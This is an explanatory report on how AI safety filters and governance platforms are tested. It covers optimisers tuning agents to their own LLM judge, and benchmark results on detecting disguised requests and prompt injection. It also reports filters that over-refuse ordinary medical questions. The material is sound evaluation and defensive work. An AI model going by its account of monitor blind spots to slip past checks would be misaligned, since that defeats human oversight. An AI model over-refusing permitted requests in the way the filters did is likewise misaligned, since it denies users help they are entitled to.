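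A new kind of evaluator, also in preview, can attach requirements to a single case without applying them to every conversation. In Microsoft's example, a reviewer notices that a refund message omitted the 30-day deadline and the processing time of five to seven business days, and those details become requirements for that case.

Gulf Air, a real airline, has worked in a similar way, though on a different kind of agent. According to Microsoft, it generated about 10,000 candidate questions for the agents that analyse its operations, and usually ran selected questions in batches of 100. The team studied the failures, changed the instructions or code, and tested again. The project lead credits the process with correcting business logic that the agents had misunderstood. Microsoft's account gives no failure rates from before or after the changes, so it does not show how well the method worked.

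### Tuning an application to its own judge

Each time a developer changes an application and keeps the version with the best score, the application adapts a little to the tests and to the judge. Microsoft's Agent Optimizer, which is in preview, automates this process by rewriting an agent's instructions and tool descriptions, trying different models and ranking the results. In Microsoft's sample configuration for the refund agent, GPT-5.4 mini both runs the original agent and serves as the evaluation model, so the agent and its judge may share blind spots.

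Choosing the best of several candidates inflates its score even if none has improved. Suppose an optimiser tries four versions on 100 cases each, and all four have a true failure rate of 5%. The best will show a failure rate of about 3% on average, by luck alone.

New test cases solve this problem. Microsoft tells developers to keep a separate set withheld from the optimiser and to use it only to decide whether to release. All requests from the same incident should go into the same set; otherwise, the optimiser could learn from one version of a case and the release test could contain another. Developers should also add recent live cases regularly, since repeated use of a fixed set gradually weakens it.

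New cases do not remove the judge's blind spots. Suppose the assistant breaks the policy in 875 of 10,000 conversations, and the judge detects 744 of these violations and misses the other 131. If an optimiser that relies on the judge then eliminates 90% of the violations of the kinds the judge detects and none of the kinds it misses, about 205 remain, a true rate of 2.1%. The assistant has improved a great deal, but the judge now detects only 36% of its violations. If the airline corrects the new flagged rate using the judge's old error rates, it will estimate a violation rate of 0.8%.

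To detect this, staff have to measure the judge's error rates again after tuning. They can also check payment records, which do not depend on any judge. Microsoft suggests sending 5% and then 25% of new sessions to the new version while the old one handles comparable traffic, and waiting until enough refunds have settled before deciding. The airline could then compare wrong and duplicate payments between the two versions.

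### A good result does not certify compliance

According to its documentation, ASSERT is "not a compliance or certification tool", and developers remain responsible for meeting their legal and contractual obligations. Microsoft adds that the results do not replace human review, live monitoring or expertise in the field. Synthetic conversations can miss failures that occur only in real use, and the tests are imprecise if the policy is vague.

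The tests also measure the assistant against the developer's policy. If the airline's policy ruled out refunds that the law requires, the assistant would pass by refusing them. A lawyer has to check the policy, and should do so before the airline generates tests from it.

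## How outsiders test the tools

Much of the evidence about these products comes from the companies that sell them. Microsoft, for example, chose the baseline for its study of ASSERT, and Google's guide to the Guardrails API gives no detection rates. Outsiders have reviewed the methods behind such tools since 2023 and have run many filters on the same labelled examples. Their results for a single product can vary widely, often because each test defines a violation differently.

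### Early reviews

In *Risky Analysis*, Kaye and Dixon (2023) reviewed AI governance tools for the World Privacy Forum, a non-profit research group. They focused on tools published by governments and international bodies, and combined a survey with a literature review and case studies on fairness and explainability. They counted written guidance and questionnaires as tools, as well as software. For example, the survey covered a self-assessment scoring system from the Canadian government and testing software from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority.

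According to VentureBeat's *Many AI governance tools include faulty AI fixes, report finds*, 38% of the 18 tools reviewed, or about seven, included "faulty fixes". Some of these were measurement methods that don't work outside their intended use. Microsoft, IBM and Google developed or distributed some of the methods, and they also build many of the AI systems that the methods measure. Kaye and Dixon warned that unevaluated tools can create false confidence, and recommended quality checks and rules against conflicts of interest. The 38% figure describes methods that public bodies recommended in 2023, and doesn't measure how often commercial filters miss violations.

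In 2024 Elias Bassani and Ignacio Sanchez published GuardBench, which combines 40 safety datasets for testing filters. In *BELLS-O* (2026), Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia consider it the closest open equivalent to their own benchmark, but point out that it reports neither cost nor delay and predates current filters.

*AprielGuard* (2025) notes that datasets and filters often define harm categories in incompatible ways, which makes comparisons of single categories unreliable. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) addresses this by relabelling 32,460 examples from nine datasets under one list of 15 categories. Several language models checked the labels, and people settled disputed cases. A shared list makes scores easier to compare, but it means testing every filter against definitions that its vendor may not have used.

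### Poly-Guard: results by field

Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) based the definitions in *POLY-GUARD* on published rules. They collected more than 150 policy documents from eight fields, including finance, law and education, and extracted over 1,000 rules with GPT-4o's help. Language models with weak safety training then wrote both rule-breaking and acceptable examples on the same subjects, so a filter that reacts only to the subject will do badly.

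The researchers tested 19 filters on the resulting collection of more than 100,000 examples. Detection rates varied widely between products and between fields:

| Filter | Messaging and posting platforms | Finance | Law | Education | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, Azure AI Content Safety | 12.7% | 0.0% | 0.3% | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| Amazon, Bedrock Guardrails | 27.9% | 53.0% | 33.1% | 43.9% | 79.7% |
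| OpenAI, newer moderation filter | 14.7% | 9.1% | 4.8% | 3.7% | 46.9% |
| Meta, Llama Guard 4 | 54.8% | 60.6% | 65.8% | 23.1% | 75.9% |
| IBM, Granite Guardian 3B | 81.6% | 86.0% | 74.3% | 84.4% | 90.0% |

Microsoft's rate for finance is zero mainly because its filter's four adjustable categories (hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm) don't cover insider trading. The low rate for messaging and posting platforms, such as Instagram and X, is harder to excuse because those platforms' rules do cover hate and threats.

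In finance, Granite Guardian also had the highest F1 of all 19 filters, 90.4 out of 100. F1 falls when a filter raises many false alarms, so Granite Guardian's high detection rate probably didn't come from flagging almost everything.

A newer version of a filter can perform worse on some rules. From Llama Guard 2 to Llama Guard 4, F1 rose from 49.7 to 62.1 on the rules of messaging and posting platforms but fell from 64.4 to 6.0 on rules from the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. A developer who upgraded because of the first result could lose most of the filter's protection against privacy violations.

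Two of the researchers also work at Virtue AI, an AI security company, though none of the 19 filters is the company's. The larger limitation for the airline is that even the finance rules cover topics such as fraud and money laundering, not refund limits.

### BELLS-O: detection, false alarms, delay and cost

BELLS-O is broader in the range of systems it tests. Waibl and colleagues, none of whom works for a guardrail vendor, tested 33 systems from 17 developers. Some were specialised filters, and others were general language models given a short instruction to classify a text as harmful or not.

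The researchers measured delay and cost as well as accuracy, because an accurate filter can still be impractical. They point out that a system that detects 95% of harmful requests but adds three seconds and costs a dollar per request cannot replace one that detects 90% in a tenth of a second for a tenth of a cent.

The main test has 1,100 harmful requests, 100 in each of 11 categories, and 300 harmless ones. The researchers wrote some by hand, took others from existing collections and generated the rest. They ran nearly every system five times. These are the results for some of the best-known products and the leading systems:

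| System | Type | Harmful requests detected | Harmless requests flagged | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, Qwen3Guard 8B (strict) | Specialised | 94.9% | 0.0% | 0.19 s |
| OpenAI, gpt-oss-120b | General | 93.5% | 0.3% | 0.72 s |
| IBM, Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | Specialised | 93.1% | 0.3% | 0.19 s |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 Flash | General | 92.1% | 0.9% | 1.42 s |
| Lakera Guard (default policy) | Specialised | 89.6% | 20.3% | 0.21 s |
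| OpenAI, GPT-5.2 | General | 89.5% | 0.3% | 1.04 s |
| OpenAI, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | Specialised | 89.0% | 0.0% | 0.51 s |
| OpenAI, moderation filter | Specialised | 74.1% | 2.3% | 0.34 s |
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | General | 74.0% | 0.0% | Not timed |
| Meta, Llama Guard 4 | Specialised | 70.4% | 2.0% | 0.29 s |
| Microsoft, Azure AI Content Safety (one run) | Specialised | 52.9% | 1.7% | Not timed |

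The best specialised filters detected about as much as the best general models, and the typical specialised filter was about five times faster. Part of that speed advantage arose because the researchers ran many of the specialised filters on their own hardware, with no network delay. Among systems they reached over the internet, the specialised filters were about three times faster.

An earlier version of the benchmark found that general models outperformed commercial filters. OpenAI's moderation filter, Llama Guard 4 and Microsoft's filter still detected far less than the leading general models. The specialised filters at the top are open models from Alibaba and IBM.

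Speed also depends on how a developer runs a model. Waibl and colleagues limited each reply to a few words and used the least reasoning available, and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b took half a second. Kazemi Rad and colleagues measured 8.1 seconds for the same model at its low reasoning setting.

Cost matters less at the airline's scale. In a second test, which used pairs of requests and answers, GPT-5.2 cost $0.95 per 1,000 pairs and gpt-oss-120b cost $0.11. Checking 10,000 answers a week would cost $9.50 with GPT-5.2 or $1.10 with gpt-oss-120b, so the airline could choose mainly on accuracy and delay. A company with a billion answers a week would pay $950,000 a week for GPT-5.2.

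Some systems did much better in this second test than on requests alone. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller Anthropic model, detected 64.6% of harmful requests but 92.1% of harmful answers. A request may only hint at the harm that the answer contains. A developer that uses a general model as a filter should therefore test it on both requests and answers before choosing which to filter.

### What an overall score hides

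Microsoft's filter had an overall detection rate of 52.9%, but the rate varied widely by category. In the four categories that correspond to the harms it covers, the filter detected 90% of requests involving hate, 93% for sexual content, 90% for self-harm and 74% for physical harm, an average of 87%. Across the other seven categories the average was 34%, including 13% for privacy and 7% for cyberattacks. The overall rate therefore understates how well the filter works for a developer who needs only the four harms it covers, but the filter can't be relied on to block other harmful content.

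OpenAI's filter has similar gaps. It detected 95% of requests about physical harm but only 38% of those about manipulation, a category that includes scams and fraud.

A customer might also disagree with some of the choices built into the categories. One of the published examples of sexual content is a question about how to avoid being recognized at a group sex party. Waibl and colleagues count it as harmful, but a dating service might allow it. Unlike SafePyramid, BELLS-O does not test whether a system can apply a policy it has just been given.

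The wording of the instruction also affects the accuracy of general models. In a separate trial, a longer instruction raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy from 74.5% to 84.5% but lowered GPT-5.2's from 93.9% to 86.1%. The researchers used the short instruction for every model, which treats them equally but doesn't show the best each can do.

The way researchers produce examples can also favour certain models. In the first run of BELLS-O, a small model from the French company Mistral scored about 97%, winning by a wide margin. The researchers became suspicious because an uncensored Mistral model had written some of the harmful requests. When they had another model reword those requests, the winner's score fell to 94%, while the other systems' scores changed little.

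Claude Haiku 4.5 helped choose which generated requests to keep. It later detected 77.4% of those kept, compared with 57.8% of the requests from other sources. Waibl and colleagues can't rule out that its choices favoured requests that are easy for Claude models to detect.

Scores can change without any new release. Over about six months, GPT-5.2's detection rate on requests fell by 4.3 points, even though the researchers had specified the same version of the model. They could not identify the cause. Lakera Guard's false-positive rate rose from 16.0% to 20.3%, probably because its vendor updated it. Most systems stayed within two points of their earlier scores.

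### Disguised requests

People who want harmful help often disguise their requests. Waibl and colleagues tested 19 systems on thousands of disguised requests, some harmful and some harmless. Five were specialised detectors of such attacks, and the rest were general models.

| System | Disguised harmful requests detected | Disguised harmless requests flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Lakera Guard (specialised) | 95.3% | 81.9% |
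| GPT-5.2 | 90.5% | 15.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 14.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.4% | 12.5% |
| GPT-5 mini | 81.5% | 7.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77.7% | 14.4% |
| PIGuard (specialised) | 72.7% | 58.5% |

Lakera Guard flagged the largest share of harmful requests, but the share of harmless requests it flagged was only 13 percentage points lower. For GPT-5.2, the gap was 75 points. The researchers say this is because specialised detectors react to how a request is disguised, while general models pay more attention to what the person wants.

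Whether flagging a disguised but harmless request is a mistake depends on the policy. BELLS-O counts it as one because the request would do no harm. But a bank might reasonably block anyone who appears to be trying to get round its safeguards, whatever they ask for, and would then consider many of these flags correct. Such a policy wouldn't justify flagging the plainly harmless, undisguised requests in the main test, 20.3% of which Lakera Guard flagged.

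The general models have an advantage, but the typical one took 37 times as long as the typical specialised detector, and the closed ones cost 10 to 100 times as much. They also have a serious weakness. Of the 19 systems, 17 detected less than half of the requests that used one kind of disguise, and the other two also flagged most of the harmless requests.

Newer or larger models rarely detected more. In five of six comparisons between models from the same family, the main improvement was fewer false alarms. GPT-5.4 had a lower false-positive rate than GPT-5.2 but also detected less. These results come from a single run, and newer models have since replaced several of those tested.

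The ranking changed again for prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that an application reads. PIGuard detected 92.1% of these attacks with 0.3% false positives, while the best general model detected 69.2%. However, the researchers had asked the general models whether a text was harmful, and an instruction that hijacks an application can look harmless. Most of the gap also came from one of the two datasets. On the other, PIGuard detected 99.0% and gpt-oss-120b detected 93.9%.

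The airline's assistant would need both kinds of check if it read customers' emails as well as their chat messages. A good score on one is little evidence of a good score on the other. BELLS-O also leaves out multi-turn conversations, agents' tool calls and real traffic, so it does not test cases such as a customer gradually persuading the assistant to pay a second $190 refund.

### The effect of leaving out borderline cases

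Waibl and colleagues kept only requests that they considered clearly harmful or clearly harmless. This makes the labels more reliable but removes many of the cases that filters are most likely to misjudge. The researchers expect borderline cases to raise the false-positive rates of both specialised and general systems and narrow the gap between them, but they did not test this.

Leaving these cases out also hides the false alarms that a strict setting can cause. Qwen3Guard can label a text "controversial" instead of safe or unsafe. Under the strict setting, which counts controversial texts as harmful, it had the leading detection rate of 94.9%. The rate drops to 82.3% if a developer lets those texts through. The strict setting flagged none of the 300 harmless requests, but none of those was meant to be controversial. On real traffic, it would probably block some acceptable messages.

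Suppose 5% of the airline's harmless messages are borderline, such as a question about packing a hunting knife. A filter that wrongly flags 0.3% of the clear messages and 20% of the borderline ones has an overall false-positive rate of about 1.3%. That is more than four times the 0.3% rate that would be measured in a test without borderline cases.

A tool that flags none of 300 harmless requests could still have a true false-positive rate of up to 1.3%. Repeating the test doesn't reduce this uncertainty, because it reuses the same requests.

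*No Free Lunch with Guardrails* (2025) describes a test that includes acceptable prompts that look harmful and counts each one a filter rejects as a usability failure. Such a test is good at finding over-refusal, but its failure rate, like that of a hostile test, does not measure how often the filter fails in ordinary use.

### Filters on medical questions

In *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested filters on medical questions, where legitimate and dangerous requests can sound alike. Their benchmark, MedHarm, contains 1,100 dangerous questions, about 40% of them presented as professional or forensic enquiries. For comparison, they also used 1,000 ordinary clinical questions from a collection based on US medical licensing exams.

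The paper gives two sets of false-positive rates:

| Filter | Dangerous questions blocked | Ordinary questions blocked, main results | Ordinary questions blocked, appendix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, Llama Guard 3 1B | 98.6% | 7.4% | 6.4% |
| Google, ShieldGemma 2B | 98.5% | 5.3% | 1.3% |
| IBM, Granite Guardian 3.2 3B | 97.5% | 3.8% | Not given |
| OpenAI, moderation filter | 46.0% | 0.2% | 0.1% |

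ShieldGemma wrongly blocks a fifth as many ordinary questions as Llama Guard according to the paper's appendix, but about 70% as many according to its main results. ShieldGemma's detection rate is also uncertain, because the paper reports 98.5%, but its own count of 1,044 blocked questions out of 1,100 gives 94.9%. This evidence is too inconsistent for a clinic to use in choosing between the two filters. Both versions of the results show a clear contrast with OpenAI's filter, which missed more than half of the dangerous questions but hardly ever blocked an ordinary one.

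The researchers also examined the replies users would receive. Without a filter, Llama 3.1 8B, a small general model from Meta, gave unsafe answers to 1.6% of the dangerous questions. An LLM judge scored its answers 96.2 out of 100 for safe helpfulness, which means avoiding dangerous details while still giving useful guidance, such as advice to see a doctor.

When the researchers put Llama Guard in front of the model, unsafe answers fell to 0.1%, but the helpfulness score fell to 1.3. The filter prevented about 17 unsafe answers, but it blocked 1,085 questions and returned a standard refusal to each. The model would have handled most of those questions safely and helpfully.

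The filter was far more useful with Mistral 7B, a less safe model. Mistral 7B gave unsafe answers to 38.9% of the questions, and the filter prevented more than 400 of those answers. Before adding an input filter, a developer should therefore measure how often the model already responds well to the requests the filter would block.

Developers can avoid some of the lost helpfulness. They choose what a blocked user sees, so they could answer a question about an overdose with an emergency number instead of a bare refusal. They could also filter the model's answers, which would let most good refusals through as long as the filter doesn't mistake a warning about a danger for dangerous advice.

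### One filter, three tests

Three filters' detection rates show how much depends on the test:

| Filter | BELLS-O, harmful requests | MedHarm | Poly-Guard, range across 12 sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, moderation filter | 74.1% | 46.0% | 0.1%–46.9% |
| Google, ShieldGemma 2B | 18.3% | 94.9% or 98.5% | 0%–40.0% |
| Microsoft, Azure AI Content Safety | 52.9% | Not tested | 0%–13.2% |

Differences in subject probably explain much of the variation in OpenAI's and Microsoft's results, but ShieldGemma's are harder to reconcile. Even in the BELLS-O categories closest to MedHarm, it detected only 58% of requests about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and 36% of those about self-harm. How the researchers set up the filter may explain part of the gap. Changing one setting, which controls randomness in the model's output, lowered ShieldGemma's score by 6.5 points between two runs of BELLS-O.

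ShieldGemma looks excellent on MedHarm but bad enough on BELLS-O that a buyer would reject it. When two tests disagree this much, buyers have to test the filter themselves in the configuration they would use.

### Vendors' rankings and Gartner's list

Buyers are more likely to see a vendor's ranking or an analyst's list than an academic benchmark. One such ranking, the AI Guardrails Index, compares 24 systems in six categories and reports their speed. Its publisher, Guardrails AI, sells guardrails, and Waibl and colleagues note that the company's own products are at the top of most categories.

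A vendor's product can rank well in the vendor's own test even if the company didn't manipulate the results, because vendors tend to build for the problems they consider important and then test for the same problems. OpenAI and Jigsaw each did better on their own data for a similar reason. A buyer can still use such a ranking to find candidates, but needs another test to choose between them.

Another benchmark, CircleGuardBench, combines accuracy, speed and resistance to attack in one score. This makes products easy to rank, but two filters with the same score can suit different applications. A very accurate filter that takes three seconds to respond is too slow for the airline's customers but would work for a team that reviews each day's conversations overnight.

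*AI Governance Platforms Reviews and Ratings*, from the research and advisory firm Gartner, covers products that oversee AI use across a whole company. Under Gartner's list of eight mandatory features, last updated in November 2025, a platform must enforce policies while applications run, keep an audit trail, connect with other tools, maintain an inventory of AI uses, manage approvals, track the use of data, collect evidence, and help manage risks and regulations.

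These features matter, since a company that doesn't know which applications it runs can't check whether they have filters. But none of the eight requires a minimum detection rate or a maximum false-positive rate, so two products could both satisfy the list even if one missed ten times as many violations as the other.

User ratings don't fill this gap. The category has 54 products. Among the first 20 listed, Microsoft Purview had the most ratings, with 11 and an average of 4.4 out of 5, while nine products had only one rating each. Gartner cautions that the reviews are individual users' opinions, not statements of fact. Users can judge whether a dashboard is easy to read, but they may never learn which violations the product missed.

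### Testing on the customer's own data

Google and Microsoft recommend testing on a customer's own examples. Independent results support this advice, since a filter's detection rate can range from almost zero to nearly 50% depending on the field.

The customer should choose and label the test examples, because a vendor may pick mostly violations that its product recognises. An airline's staff, for example, know that promising a bereavement refund after travel is a violation and that an angry complaint about a cancelled flight is not.

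Labelling thousands of messages is expensive, but the airline can compare two filters by labelling only the messages on which they disagree. When the filters agree, they are both right or both wrong, so the message doesn't help to show which is better. Suppose they disagree on 120 of 10,000 messages. Staff read those 120 and find that filter A was right on 80 and filter B on 40, so filter A made 40 fewer mistakes. Staff should count missed violations and false alarms separately, because the airline may care more about one than the other.

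Waibl and colleagues used the same principle to decide which differences were real. Of the 1,100 harmful requests, Qwen3Guard detected 34 that a filter called PolyGuard-Qwen missed, and PolyGuard-Qwen detected 12 that Qwen3Guard missed. If the two were equally good, each would account for about half of these 46 detections, and a split as uneven as 34 to 12 would occur only about 0.2% of the time.

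The comparison with gpt-oss-120b was closer, at 40 to 23. A gap at least that large would occur by chance about 4% of the time. The researchers did not count this as a real difference because they had made ten comparisons. If the ten were independent and all the filters equally good, the chance of at least one result that rare would be about 36%. A buyer who tries many products should therefore confirm the winner on new messages.

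This method shows which of two filters is better, but not how good either one is, because both may miss the same violations. To estimate how good each filter is, staff also need to read a random sample of the messages on which the filters agree. A company whose staff aren't allowed to read customers' messages can't use this method on live traffic, a problem CorrectGuard tries to address.

### Measuring whether a platform prevents incidents

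BELLS-O and Poly-Guard measure filters in isolation. A company that buys a whole platform also depends on alerts, reviewers and the speed of fixes. For example, even an excellent filter prevents little if it only logs violations and nobody reads the log.

Comparing incident counts from before and after a company installs the platform can be misleading. Monitoring uncovers problems that previously went unnoticed, so recorded incidents may rise even as real ones fall. Outsiders should measure the outcome using a record that exists with or without the platform, such as the airline's payments.

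A fairer test would randomly assign conversations to run with or without the platform's protections. Sankar and colleagues similarly ran the same simulated tasks with and without their guard. With real customers, the airline would need an independent limit on refunds in both groups to prevent serious losses in the unprotected one.

The test would also need many conversations. Suppose 1 in 1,000 conversations normally leads to a wrong refund, and the platform halves that rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the usual 5% significance level, the airline would need about 47,000 conversations in each group. At 10,000 conversations a week across both groups, that would take more than nine weeks. A vendor with many customers could finish much sooner by pooling their results, but an outside group should then define what counts as an incident before the trial begins.
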